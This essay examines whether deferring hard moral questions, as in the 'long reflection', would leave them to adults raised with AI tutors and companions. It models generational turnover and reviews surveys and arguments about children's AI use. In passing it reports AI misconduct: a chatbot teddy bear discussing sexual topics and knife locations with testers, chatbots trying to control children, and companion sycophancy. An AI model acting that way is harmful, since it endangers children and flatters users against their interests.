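# Children raised with AI tutors and companions as the people who would later settle deferred value questions

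## Postponing the hard value questions, and who would then answer them

Some philosophers who write about the long-term future think humanity should get through the transition to advanced AI first and settle the hardest questions of value afterwards. *Deferral* is the policy of leaving those questions open until then. Careful people still disagree about them, and the answers might matter a great deal once a civilisation has the technology to act on them. Should it spread to other stars at all? Is the best future one of art and varied human flourishing, or one of as much plain bliss as possible? Does it matter more to create very good lives or to prevent very bad ones?

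Proposed delays in settling the hard value questions range from centuries to a million years. Even a few decades would be enough for births and deaths to replace much of the adult population. Many of the people who then answered the questions would have grown up with AI systems that helped them study, kept them company and chose what they watched.

### Why wait

The case for deferral starts from moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral view is correct. The philosopher William MacAskill made this case in two podcast interviews in 2018, and *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the main passages on the effective altruism movement's online forum. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was brilliant, morally serious and ahead of his time on many issues, but defended slavery on the grounds that some people's good lives depended on it. Past societies were very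 confident in views that now look abominable. MacAskill infers that present societies probably hold some such views too, without being able to tell which.

People who favor deferring hard value questions fear a moral mistake that later generations could not correct, as they can ordinary ones. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, argue that values, institutions and distributions of power can become locked in, leaving the long-run future much worse than it might have been even though humanity survives. If advanced AI makes such lock-in possible, acting on the best moral guesses of the 2020s risks making their errors permanent, whereas waiting keeps options open while understanding improves.

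The best-known form of deferral is the *long reflection*, a proposed period in which humanity works out what is valuable before it takes irreversible steps. EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia-style entry, places it second in a sequence of three stages that the philosopher Toby Ord laid out in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity first reaches existential security, when the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster has become very low. It then undertakes the reflection, and only afterwards sets about realising its potential.

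In the passages that MichaelA quotes, Ord expects ordinary life and progress in most fields to continue while the hard value questions are postponed. His rough model is the Renaissance, whose intellectual projects ran for centuries across many fields. Before each step that could fix the course of the future, people would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aim, but they would not need to have finished the whole inquiry. Ord also allows that some ethical questions about the long term may prove too urgent to postpone, and he suggests delays or large supermajorities for choices that would close off many others. Deferral would therefore cover only the questions where a wrong answer would be both grave and final.

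In 2018 MacAskill imagined something grander, with perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years what is of value. He thought it would be reckless to tell very capable AI systems to find out what is right and then do it, even though he has some sympathy for the view that there are moral facts to find. AI systems could supply arguments and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, but people would make the judgments, or would at least hand them over gradually, over a very long time. Leaving the judgments to people makes it important what those people are like.

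MacAskill has since widened the idea. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works, he introduces *viatopia* (roughly, "by way of this place") as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The long reflection is one version of it. He compares viatopia to the position of a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but knows that a good education will keep her options open. He contrasts it with utopianism, which picks an ideal end state and aims for it, and with "protopianism", which fixes the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks utopias have aged badly and that protopianism gives no way of choosing priorities when many huge problems arrive together.

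MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very low catastrophic risk. It also includes conditions for steering well: many futures stay possible, better arguments tend to win, and people are able and motivated to reflect on their values. In an interview summarised in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (80000_Hours, 2026), he likened the aim to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions and left the outcomes to later experiment.

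### How long

Proposed lengths for the reflection differ by a factor of thousands. Ord guesses "centuries (or more)", according to the EA Forum. Hilary Greaves and others suggest perhaps tens of thousands of years in the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, and the writer Wei Dai suggests thousands or millions. MacAskill suggested 10,000 years in one 2018 interview and perhaps a million in another that year. MichaelA suspects that the reflection should and will take less than 10,000 years. Other writers expect it to be very short because AI would do most of the thinking at high speed.

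None of the long figures is based on an estimate of how much time moral inquiry needs. MacAskill argues instead that a long delay would use up little of humanity's future. Earth may stay habitable for another half a billion to a billion years, and the stars will burn for far longer, so even a million-year delay would take up about a thousandth of the time available on Earth alone. This shows that humanity could wait that long without losing much of its future, but not that the extra time would bring better answers.

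Critics also dispute whether the stages can be kept apart. According to the EA Forum, they object that getting existential risk close to zero would itself require large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, world government and cognitive enhancement, which were supposed to wait for the reflection. If they are right, only some questions could be deferred at best, but it would still matter who is around to take those up.

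### The people who would do the reflecting

The *reflecting population* is the people who would in fact deliberate. People who argue for deferral tend to assume that this population will be a good one. MacAskill writes in *Viatopia* that any utopia designed today would look abhorrent to "our more-enlightened descendants", a phrase that presupposes their judgment will be better than ours. History gives some support for that assumption but no guarantee, and Ord does not claim one. When an interviewer asked him whether the long reflection might end up looking like present-day politics, he agreed that political discourse is very poor and said that people would have to try very hard to do better.

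Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA quotes at length, also questions this assumption, writing about moral views that prioritize preventing bad outcomes. He argues that leaving moral philosophy to our descendants works well if philosophically sophisticated and modest altruists control the future. But in that case most of the worst futures will already have been avoided, so the policy helps most where it is least needed. Gloor is concerned with who ends up with power, not with how they were raised, but his argument applies here too because the value of deferring these questions depends on the people who later answer them.

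Upbringing matters here because of *moral formation*, the process by which a child acquires values, habits of judgment and a sense of who counts morally. Parents, friends, schools, religions and stories have always contributed to it, and two kinds of AI product may now do so too. An *AI tutor* is a conversational AI system that someone uses for learning, whether a general chatbot or a product built for teaching. *Answer-giving tutors* supply solutions on request, while *guided tutors* offer hints and questions and withhold the answer. An *AI companion* is a chatbot that people use, or a company sells, for friendship, emotional support or role-play. A general chatbot can be both tutor and companion to the same child.

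If children who use these products differ from adults in some moral attitude, the difference could be an age effect or a cohort effect. An *age effect* comes with growing older. Most people need reading glasses by their fifties, for example, whatever year they were born. A *cohort effect* belongs to people born at about the same time and stays with them. Engineers who trained in the 1950s can use a slide rule, while most who trained in the 1990s can't, and ageing won't change that. A survey conducted on a single date can't separate the two effects, because the younger respondents were also born later. The distinction is crucial for deferral because today's ten-year-olds will have outgrown an age effect by the time they are fifty and deliberating about the future of civilisation, but they will still show a cohort effect.

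### How quickly the adults change

*Generational turnover* is the replacement of one set of adults by those born later, and a simple model gives its pace. Assume equal numbers of adults at every age from 18 to 82, which makes 65 one-year age groups. Count as formed with AI everyone aged 10 or under in 2026, along with everyone born later. The oldest of them turn 18 after 8 years, in 2034. From then on they take over one more of the 65 age groups every year, so that after T years their share of all adults is

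(T − 8) / 65

for any T between 8 and 73. After 30 years the share is 22/65, or 34%. After 50 years it is 42/65, or 65%, and after 73 years, in 2099, it is everyone. Even Ord's "centuries" would outlast the changeover.

In the real world, young cohorts are larger than old ones, which speeds up turnover. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives United Nations figures for 2026 of 629 million people aged 20 to 24, 380 million aged 60 to 64 and 95 million aged 80 to 84. Population ageing slows turnover, and the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) projects that people aged 65 and over will go from 10.5% of the world's population in 2025 to 19.6% in 2060.

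With a rough correction from population projections, the share of adults in 2056 who were raised with AI rises from 34% in the simple model to about 39%. About 1.45 billion people are aged 10 or under in 2026. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) gives United Nations projections of 645 million under-fives in 2030 and 656 million in 2050, or around 130 million children for each year of birth. Twelve more years of births will have reached adulthood by 2056. With a few per cent deducted for early deaths, that makes about 2.9 billion adults raised with AI. Subtracting the under-18s from the world total in Visic's *Population Projections by Country to 2100* leaves about 7.5 billion adults that year. The same method gives a share of about two thirds in 2076.

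The later figures can be checked against population projections. Everyone who was over 10 in 2026 and is still alive in 2080 will be 65 or older by then. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects about 2.2 billion people of that age by the late 2070s, out of roughly 8.1 billion adults. The remaining adults, about 73%, would have been raised with AI, which is close to the 71% that the formula gives for 2080.

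The model's figure of 100% in 2099 is too high, because not everyone dies at 82. The United Nations projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will come at age 80 or later. About 1.85 billion people are between 11 and 24 in 2026, and they would be between 84 and 97 in 2099. If a quarter of them were still alive (an illustrative rate, not a United Nations figure), they would make up about 6% of adults.

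| Years from 2026 | Year | Simple model | With population projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2056 | 34% | about 39% |
| 50 | 2076 | 65% | about 67% |
| 54 | 2080 | 71% | about 73% |
| 73 | 2099 | 100% | about 94% |

So the age structure makes little difference. The other assumptions matter more. The cut-off at age 10, for example, is arbitrary. A fifteen-year-old in 2026 may have used chatbots through most of secondary school, and raising the cut-off to 15 increases the simple share after 30 years from 34% to 42%. Counting only people born after 2026 lowers it to 18%.

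The model also counts every child in these cohorts as raised with AI, which is certainly false. If only 60% of each cohort were raised this way, the share after 50 years would be 39%, and it could never rise above 60%. Much depends on where children live. According to Visic's figures, about 40% of Nigerians are under 15, compared with 11% of Japanese. The United Nations expects the growing countries of sub-Saharan Africa to hold about a third of humanity by 2100. How many adults in 2100 had an AI tutor will therefore depend heavily on whether such tutors reach children there.

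The group that reflects on the deferred questions need not be a cross-section of adults. A council of people aged 50 to 70 would have no members raised with AI until 2066, but after 2086 all of its members would have been. Older adults are not a control group, because AI may influence them too. 80,000 Hours reports that hundreds of millions of people already consult AI systems on personal matters such as therapy, political opinions and how to treat others. MacAskill cites the effect on people's capacity for moral reflection as one reason to care how companies design these systems. Someone who was 40 in 2026 may reason differently at 70 because of AI, but the younger group will have had AI around while their values were first forming.

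Younger generations will replace older ones whether or not humanity defers the hard value questions, so deferral changes only who answers them. If humanity took up the questions in the early 2030s, nearly all the adults answering them would have spent their early childhood without chatbots, and by MacAskill's own argument they would probably be badly wrong about something important. If it waited until 2080, up to three quarters of the adults would have grown up with AI. Is this difference in who answers a reason against waiting?

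## How many children use AI tutors and companions, and under what rules

In the turnover model, every child aged 10 or under in 2026 counts as raised with AI. Surveys in the United States and Australia suggest that most children there have at least tried it. Far fewer use it every day, and only about one in twenty American children would take a personal problem to a chatbot before a person. The share of future adults "raised with AI" depends heavily on which of these groups the phrase describes.

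### How many use AI at all

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers younger children than the other recent surveys. Common Sense Media, a US research and advocacy group focused on children and technology, hired the polling firm SSRS to survey 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 from 18 to 26 March 2026. SSRS recruited the children through parents on its survey panel. Of the children, 86% said they used or interacted with AI, 52% at least once a week and 24% every day.

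The 86% figure is very generous because the definition shown to the children included the AI summaries above search results, which a child can use without choosing to. Chatbot use is a more relevant measure here, and 67% of the children had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17.

Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) reports similar use among teenagers. Pew surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. Common Sense Media's somewhat higher figures from half a year later could reflect growth or just different question wording.

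Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 between 2 February and 4 March 2026. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% had used an AI assistant, meaning a chatbot marketed mainly for tasks and information, such as ChatGPT. About 16% of all the children used an assistant or companion at least daily. The sample came from a volunteer online panel, with quotas to make it resemble the population in age, gender and region. The quotas can't correct for other differences between families who join such panels and families who don't.

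Use also varies a lot between countries. In *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,850 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital in November and December 2025. They included only teenagers who had already used a chatbot, so the figures don't describe all teenagers in each country. In Brazil, 46% used chatbots daily, compared with 36% in the United States and about 20% in France. None of the four surveys covers sub-Saharan Africa, where a large share of the adults of 2100 will grow up.

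### What children use as a tutor

For most American children, the AI tutor is a general chatbot. Common Sense Media found that 38% had used an AI tool built for learning, such as Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo. But when children named the AI they used most, 40% said ChatGPT and only 4% named an educational tool.

Among children who use AI, 85% use it for schoolwork and 21% do so every day. These daily users make up about 18% of all children aged 9 to 17. When asked whom they would turn to first for homework help, 58% of all children chose a trusted adult and 23% chose a chatbot. Among those aged 16 and 17, 38% chose a chatbot.

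*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in ten teenagers in the same Pew survey said chatbots help with all or most of their schoolwork. The share was 20% in households with incomes under $30,000 and 7% in those above $75,000.

These surveys provide less evidence on whether chatbots guide children through problems or just give them answers, and that evidence is mixed. Bickham and colleagues found that 40% of the American boys in their sample, and 28% of the girls, often used chatbots to complete an entire assignment. But 77% of the AI users in Common Sense Media's survey agreed that they usually try to solve a problem themselves before asking AI. Children may overstate this a little, and the same child can do both at different times.

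Some children use AI through their schools. About 44% of the AI users in the Common Sense Media survey used it on a school computer or tablet. Some governments have arranged tutors for whole school systems. Estonia agreed with OpenAI in February 2025 to provide ChatGPT Edu, a version for education, to secondary schools, starting with the 10th and 11th grades. In December 2025, El Salvador and Elon Musk's xAI announced a plan to bring the company's Grok chatbot to more than a million pupils over two years. With a single contract, a government can determine which tutor most of the country's children use.

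### Why one survey found 72% and another 8%

Estimates of how many children use AI companions vary far more than estimates of how many use AI in general. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report for Common Sense Media, found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion. Herbert and colleagues found 8% among Australian children.

The surveys' results differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Robb and Mann described companions to respondents as a kind of digital friend or character that is always available for a conversation, for example to chat about your day or get another perspective on something tough. They said the survey wasn't about homework helpers, but they included ChatGPT and Claude when someone used them as companions. Herbert and colleagues showed children a list of named products and sorted the products by how companies market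 them. A teenager who told ChatGPT about a quarrel with a friend could therefore count as a companion user in the American survey but would count as an assistant user in the Australian one.

*One-Third of Teens Are as 'Satisfied' Talking to a Chatbot* (Klein, 2025) reports that Michael Robb, who led the research, wondered whether some American teenagers had confused AI companions with the general chatbots that resemble them. Other survey answers make this plausible. When Robb and Mann asked all respondents how they used or viewed AI companions, 46% chose "as a tool or program" and only 9% chose "as a friend or best friend".

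Age and country explain much less of the gap. The American respondents were 13 to 17 and the Australians 10 to 17, but counting only teenagers raises the Australian figure just from 8% to 10%. Use of Character.AI, which lets users talk with invented characters, gives a rough measure of the difference between the countries. Pew found that 9% of American teenagers had used it, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, compared with 5% of Australians aged 10 to 17. Scaling up the Australian 8% by the same ratio gives about 14%, still far below 72%.

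A single survey can produce very different figures depending on the definition used. Herbert and colleagues report the Australian percentages as shares of users. In the table below, the two figures marked "about" are those percentages converted to shares of all children surveyed.

| What counts | Who | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any companion, including ChatGPT used as one | US, 13–17 | 72% | Robb and Mann |
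| Any personal or social use of a chatbot, including health advice | Australia, 10–17 | about 43% | Herbert and colleagues |
| Social interaction or relationships with a companion | US, 13–17 | 33% | Robb and Mann |
| Talking to a chatbot about feelings or challenges | Australia, 10–17 | about 17% | Herbert and colleagues |
| Emotional support from a companion | US, 13–17 | 12% | Robb and Mann |
| Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | US, 13–17 | 12% | McClain and colleagues |
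| A product marketed as a companion | Australia, 10–17 | 8% | Herbert and colleagues |

The two American surveys agree on how many teenagers use chatbots for emotional support, even though one of them produced the 72% figure. It is likely that about one American teenager in eight had done so by 2025, and that many more had tried something that could be considered a companion.

The Australian survey also shows that counting only companion products would miss much of children's personal and social use of AI. Half of the children who had used an assistant had used it for a personal or social purpose. They were about as likely to discuss their feelings with an assistant (20%) as companion users were with a companion (23%), although the second group was small. If talking with AI shapes children's values, much of the effect could come from products that aren't sold as companions.

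### Trying a companion and relying on one

In Robb and Mann's survey, 52% of teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month, and 13% used them daily. Among those who had tried one, 80% spent more time with real friends than with AI companions, and 13% spent about equal time with each. Another 6%, or roughly 4% of all teenagers surveyed, spent more time with the companions.

The 80% figure is reassuring about the typical user, but it is weak evidence about heavy users. More than a quarter of users used a companion less than a few times a month, and almost any friendship takes up more time than that. Robb and Mann also counted time with friends online as well as in person. Time is also an imperfect measure of influence. A third of users had at some point chosen a companion over a real person for an important or serious conversation, although only 4% did so frequently.

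In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 56% of children said they would go first to a trusted adult to discuss feelings or a personal problem, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16% would go first to a chatbot.

Daily users report more attachment to AI and more reliance on it than other users do. Of the American daily users Bickham and colleagues surveyed, 49% agreed that they had developed a close relationship with their chatbot, against 17% of less frequent users. The same proportion felt the need to consult a chatbot before making decisions, against 18% of less frequent users. Common Sense Media found that 42% of daily users would find it hard to go without AI for a month, compared with 20% of all AI users.

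Common Sense Media also found that 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of children who used AI less than monthly or never. But none of these findings shows that chatbots made the daily users dependent or isolated. Lonely children may turn to AI more, as Common Sense Media points out. The Australian figures fit that possibility, since 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion, compared with 7% of children without a disability. If heavy users later hold different values, that could partly reflect who they were before they started using AI.

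### Children under nine

All four surveys start at age nine or later, so they leave out the years when children first learn to share, take turns and keep promises. Voice assistants and talking toys probably matter more at those ages than typed chatbots, because a child can use them before learning to read. Herbert and colleagues excluded home assistants such as Alexa and Siri from theirs. Common Sense Media recorded these assistants only when a child aged nine or over named one as the AI they used most, and about 1% did.

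AI toys put a chatbot inside something a small child may cuddle and talk to alone. For example, the Singapore company FoloToy sold Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear had discussed sexual topics with its testers and told them where to find knives. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling it. The case shows that such toys can reach the market without adequate safeguards, but it doesn't show how many children own one.

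The surveys also largely leave out the third influence on these childhoods, media chosen by algorithms. Robb's slides for parents in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* describe the recommendation feeds of YouTube and TikTok as AI that children use every day, often without realizing it, so a child who said she never used AI could still have spent hours watching what an algorithm picked.

### The rules, and whether anyone enforces them

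The age limit in a company's terms of use is the rule that most directly governs a child's access. In July 2025, OpenAI required users to be at least 13 and Anthropic required them to be at least 18, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). On 13 March 2026, Herbert and colleagues checked the terms of the products in their survey. Of the nine assistants they list, only Anthropic's Claude was restricted to adults. Six of the companions, including Replika, Nomi and Chai, were also restricted to adults.

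Age limits do not reliably keep children from using AI products. Robb and Mann wrote in 2025 that companion platforms relied on users to report their own age. In Australia, 5% of children had used a product whose terms restrict it to adults. Herbert and colleagues could not tell whether those children had bypassed an age check or never faced one. The limit of 13 seems even weaker, since 58% of Americans aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot, though some may have used a parent's account or a product that allows younger children under supervision.

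In mid-2025, Robb and Mann described Character.AI as marketed to children as young as 13. The company went beyond asking users their age that October, when it announced that it would stop those under 18 from holding open-ended chats by 25 November. Surveys that ask whether a child has *ever* used the product will still count teenagers who used it before the change.

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes, which set legal rules about content, began to apply to AI services on 9 March 2026. According to Herbert and colleagues, the codes aim to protect children from pornography, high-impact violence and material that promotes disordered eating or self-harm. The eSafety survey ended five days before the codes took effect, so it provides a baseline but no evidence about compliance. One in five children who had used these products reported a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction, most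 often an attempt by the chatbot to control them in some way. Only 11% said that every product they had used offered a way to report a problem.

California has focused on disclosure and safety. Its Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Further duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must then tell the user that the companion is an AI, repeat this at least every three hours with a suggestion to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue.

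China addresses attachment more directly. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules that called for a guardian's consent before a minor used an emotional companion, and for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. Rules on human-like AI services took effect there in July 2026.

The Australian codes and the California law address easily named dangers, such as sexual material and encouragement of self-harm. A companion could comply with both and still agree with everything a child said. Robb and Mann list this *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with users and approve of what they did, among the features that make companions engaging. It may matter more for most children's moral formation than the rarer content that the rules forbid.

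### What today's use can say about a whole childhood

No respondent in any of these surveys has had a whole childhood with AI chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the 17-year-olds in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey were 13 or 14 and the 9-year-olds were 5 or 6. Children born after the release will start turning 9 in late 2031 and 18 in late 2040.

The differences between ages are also hard to project forward. Common Sense Media found daily use among 17% of those aged 9 to 12 and 30% of those aged 16 and 17. Much of the gap is probably an age effect, because older children have more homework and are more likely to use AI on their own device. If so, today's nine-year-olds will use AI more by 17 even if the technology stops improving. If the technology also spreads, they will use it more at 17 than today's 17-year-olds do. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey with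 new groups of children, which will show whether the nine-year-olds of 2030 use AI more than those of 2026. Finding out what happens to their values will require a study that follows the same children for decades.

Present figures still show how much the turnover estimate depends on what counts as being raised with AI. In the simple model, people raised with AI make up 65% of adults after 50 years. If American rates from 2026 applied to all of them and never changed, those who had used AI at all as children would make up about 56% of adults in 2076, those who had used it daily about 16%, and those who would have taken a personal problem to a chatbot first about 3%. These are not forecasts, since use is likely to grow and most of the world's children do not live like American ones. But an argument against deferral based on AI tutors in general could apply to most of the reflecting population,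 while one based on children confiding in AI before people would, at present rates, apply to very few of them.

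## The view that children raised with AI would deliberate worse

People who warn about children and AI usually write about parenting, schools or product safety, and seldom discuss deferral. But several think a childhood spent with conversational machines would damage abilities people need to work things out together. If they are right, that is a reason not to leave the hardest value questions to the adults of 2080.

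### Learning from speakers who can answer for what they say

Zak Stein, a researcher on child development and education, gives the most philosophical version of this worry in *The Personhood Conferral Problem* (2024). He starts from how knowledge builds up over generations. Citing the psychologist Michael Tomasello, he suggests that humans differ from other animals in how well they take another's perspective and attend to the same thing together for long stretches. These abilities let adults pass on tools, institutions and ideas through language, and each generation can then improve on what it received.

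Stein next considers the difference between saying something and just producing words. He follows the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that making a claim means taking responsibility for it. A speaker commits herself to whatever follows from her claim, and other people can hold her to it, whereas a calculator that displays 4 has no such obligations. Stein's example is a shopkeeper who hangs a "closed" sign on the door and keeps selling. She owes her customers an explanation, and if she does it often enough, the sign will stop meaning anything.

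Stein thinks a chatbot, however fluent, is in the same position as the calculator. Human feedback during training changes the chatbot's outputs, but it has no reputation to protect and no need to belong to a group. Children have both, and they become responsible speakers because the people around them treat them as answerable for their words. They learn to treat others the same way. Stein fears that children who mostly talked to machines would miss this and could not take part in shared inquiry, including science, which depends on people holding one another to the truth.

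He therefore fears convincing machines more than clumsy ones. The better a machine imitates a person, the more readily people will let it act as a tutor or even a guardian. In his worst case, the first generation "raised by machines" can no longer see itself as the same species as its ancestors. He calls this "the death of our humanity, as distinct from the death of humanity".

Stein compares the danger to one that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas saw in advanced genetic engineering. On Stein's reading, Habermas argues that irresponsible use of a technology could undermine irreplaceable parts of human socialisation, and so exclude people who are biologically human from a fully human life. Stein adds that children raised by machines would have left the moral world of all earlier humans without consenting to leave. The comparison explains why the concern would remain even if those children grew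 up content. But no child consents to their upbringing, so the lack of consent matters only if AI destroys something that ordinary upbringings preserve.

One can accept that a chatbot can't be held responsible and still doubt that it makes children deliberate worse. The shopkeeper answers for the "closed" sign, and a company could answer for its AI tutor as a publisher answers for a textbook. Children have long learned from textbooks without losing the ability to argue. Stein would reply that nobody mistakes a textbook for a person, whereas designers build chatbots to seem like one. Even so, a child who talks to a chatbot for an hour may spend the rest of the day with people who hold her to what she says. Stein's argument is about children whom machines *predominantly* raise, and few children in 2026 come close to that. His paper contains no measurements of children. As evidence of where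 things are heading, he points to how "screen-addicted" young people cope with demanding social situations.

Stein thinks he has shown that the concern is reasonable, though he does not claim to have proved the harm. In his view, a reasonable concern should put the burden of proving safety on the companies that profit from children's attachment to humanlike AI. He applies the same concern to non-commercial educational products. He proposes a minimum age of 18 for deeply humanlike systems and, because adults are susceptible too, design rules for every age group.

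He has since emphasized mild and widespread damage. In the Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here*, he argues that extreme cases of AI-related delusion distract from attachment problems too slight for a clinical diagnosis, such as preferring intimacy with machines to intimacy with people. This version of his argument doesn't require machines to have raised anyone, so it could apply to many more children.

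### Companions and small children

In After Babel's *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions*, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt urges parents not to buy AI companions or AI toys. He thinks society should presume that a technology which radically alters childhood is harmful until someone shows that it is safe, because scientists often take decades to agree about such harms. He asks whether parents would send their children to play with friendly-seeming aliens as soon as they landed.

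Haidt's presumption comes from his view of what social media did to children, which other researchers dispute. He writes that AI companions "will replace — not augment" the human relationships children need, but his evidence doesn't support that much confidence. He acknowledges that research is very sparse and that no study shows lasting effects in either direction. The main study he cites, by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, found lower wellbeing among people who used chatbots for companionship, especially those with few offline friends. Loneliness could explain some of that. Most American teenagers who have tried an AI companion still spend more time with real friends.

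The same post includes an extract from Mandy McLean that is more relevant to the concern about deliberation. McLean asks what happens when a whole generation forgets how to hold hard conversations, deal with rejection or build trust. People who can't sit through a serious disagreement would probably be poor judges of moral questions, which isn't necessarily true of people with low wellbeing.

Todd Grindal, who runs the education division of the research institute SRI, is more worried about preschoolers than about teenagers. In *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*, he recounts an experiment from the early 1930s. The psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son Donald, with the same routines and comforts. Gua soon walked more upright and understood some language. But the Kelloggs stopped after nine months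 because, in Grindal's account, Donald had started behaving like a chimpanzee. Grindal concludes that small children learn to be like their companions as well as learning from them.

This anecdote is weak evidence. It concerns one child who lived with Gua around the clock, and it ends when he was about a year and a half old, so it can't show whether such habits last. Grindal's developmental argument is better. He writes that most teenagers know a companion is a machine and treat it as a tool, but preschoolers are still working out where pretending ends. They often can't tell whether they saw something, imagined it or heard it from someone, and they readily attribute feelings to objects. Most preschoolers can currently tell an AI from a person because the AI pauses too long or sounds stilted, but engineers can fix those flaws.

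Grindal also thinks small children need other people to frustrate them. Most children under five assume that others see and want the same things they do, and they learn otherwise within a few minutes of sharing toys. A companion that never refuses, misunderstands or leaves would not teach them this. He doesn't want to ban these products, but he asks for companions that are open about being machines, limits on the data they collect, and design norms against features that exploit a small child's weak self-control.

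Some AI products already reach this age group. In a 2025 poll, nearly 30% of American parents with children aged 8 or under said their children had used AI learning tools, according to Axios' *Human attention is childhood's next digital divide* (2026). The article also cites a finding by the online safety company Aura that nearly half of children aged 7 to 11 said talking to a digital companion felt like talking to "a character or a friend". That wording is too loose to support much, because children also talk to puppets as characters.

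In a University of Chicago podcast, the physician Dana Suskind uses the term "artificial attachment" for what she fears if AI takes over part of parenting. She told Axios that human connection could become a luxury, with some parents able to give their children a low-tech childhood while other children "get the artificial replacement". If that happened, the people who later deliberated might come mostly from the privileged families, as members of such bodies often do. They might then have had more human contact as children than most people, but they would be judging on behalf of a majority whose upbringing they hadn't shared.

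We don't yet know how often any of this happens. In *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) write that data on children who form relationships with AI are scarce, although the products are already in bedrooms, classrooms and daycares.

### From these warnings to an argument against deferral

None of these writers argues that humanity should settle its value questions sooner. The argument below combines their warnings with the turnover figures and a concern in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) that societies may not recover from bad ways of forming beliefs.

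1. If humanity defers the hard value questions for several decades, most of the people who answer them will have grown up with AI. (*Empirical*)
2. Growing up with AI weakens independent reasoning, responsiveness to other people, judgment of who counts morally, or variety of outlook. (*Empirical, except that calling a judgment of who counts "weaker" assumes a moral view*)
3. The weakness lasts into adulthood. (*Empirical*)
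4. People who have it will answer value questions less well. (*Partly a value judgment, since it depends on what good deliberation is*)
5. They may not notice what they lack, and so may not correct for it. (*Empirical, but hard to test*)
6. Waiting is therefore not neutral, because it passes the questions to people who are in this respect worse at answering them. (*Conclusion*)

The argument is harder to refute because it requires only one of the kinds of damage it attributes to AI, but some kinds could affect many more people than others. Ordinary homework help could weaken reasoning across most of a generation, while damage from confiding in a chatbot before a person would be rare at present rates.

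The sources also support the four kinds of damage very unevenly. Haidt, McLean and Grindal are mainly concerned with responsiveness to other people. Stein also covers reasoning, discussing "cognitive atrophy" in Future of Life Institute's *How AI Hacks Your Brain's Attachment System*. Forethought gives a reason why a decline in reasoning might go unchecked. Until now, groups have partly depended on accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence. If AI systems made all their decisions, people's own thinking could get much worse without them losing any power. None of these writers treats loss of variety as a central concern, and the case for expecting it rests mostly on how few companies supply the tutors.

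Stein is a problematic source for the claim about who counts morally, because he holds that machines can never be persons, however complex they become. On that view, a generation that treated them as persons would be making a terrible mistake. But which digital minds deserve moral consideration is one of the questions Forethought says humanity may need to answer, and careful people disagree about it. Someone who counts the next generation's sympathy for machines as damage has already answered a question that deferral would leave open. If some AI systems turn out to have moral standing, people who grew up with them might be quicker to see it.

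On this view, a later generation may be unable to fix the problem because it may not notice its own weakness. Stein expects "widespread but imperceptible insanity" and asks how anyone would know when young people had passed a critical point. Forethought argues more soberly that if a society's ways of forming beliefs get bad enough, its members may lack the judgment to switch to better ones. It sees the greatest danger in fields such as ethics, which have few objective standards for checking answers. Someone whose views had changed for the worse might sincerely approve of the result.

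However, people can fail to notice a weakness in themselves that others could measure. Researchers could compare children with different exposure to AI. Most adults in 2056 would still be people who were over 10 in 2026, and they could say if younger colleagues seemed unable to follow an argument or tolerate an opponent. But older people have long complained about the young, so their testimony would need to come with test results. Adults of the 2020s can also fail to notice their own weaknesses, and their moral blind spots are MacAskill's reason for waiting.

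Even if every premise were true, it would not follow that humanity should stop waiting. Deferral may also bring better arguments, more knowledge and time to find old mistakes. The premises imply that waiting also does harm, but they provide no way to tell whether the harm outweighs these gains.

### Settling more now, or protecting childhood

One possible conclusion is that humanity should settle more of the hard questions while most adults are still people who grew up without chatbots. This would avoid the feared damage, but it would risk locking in the moral errors of the 2020s.

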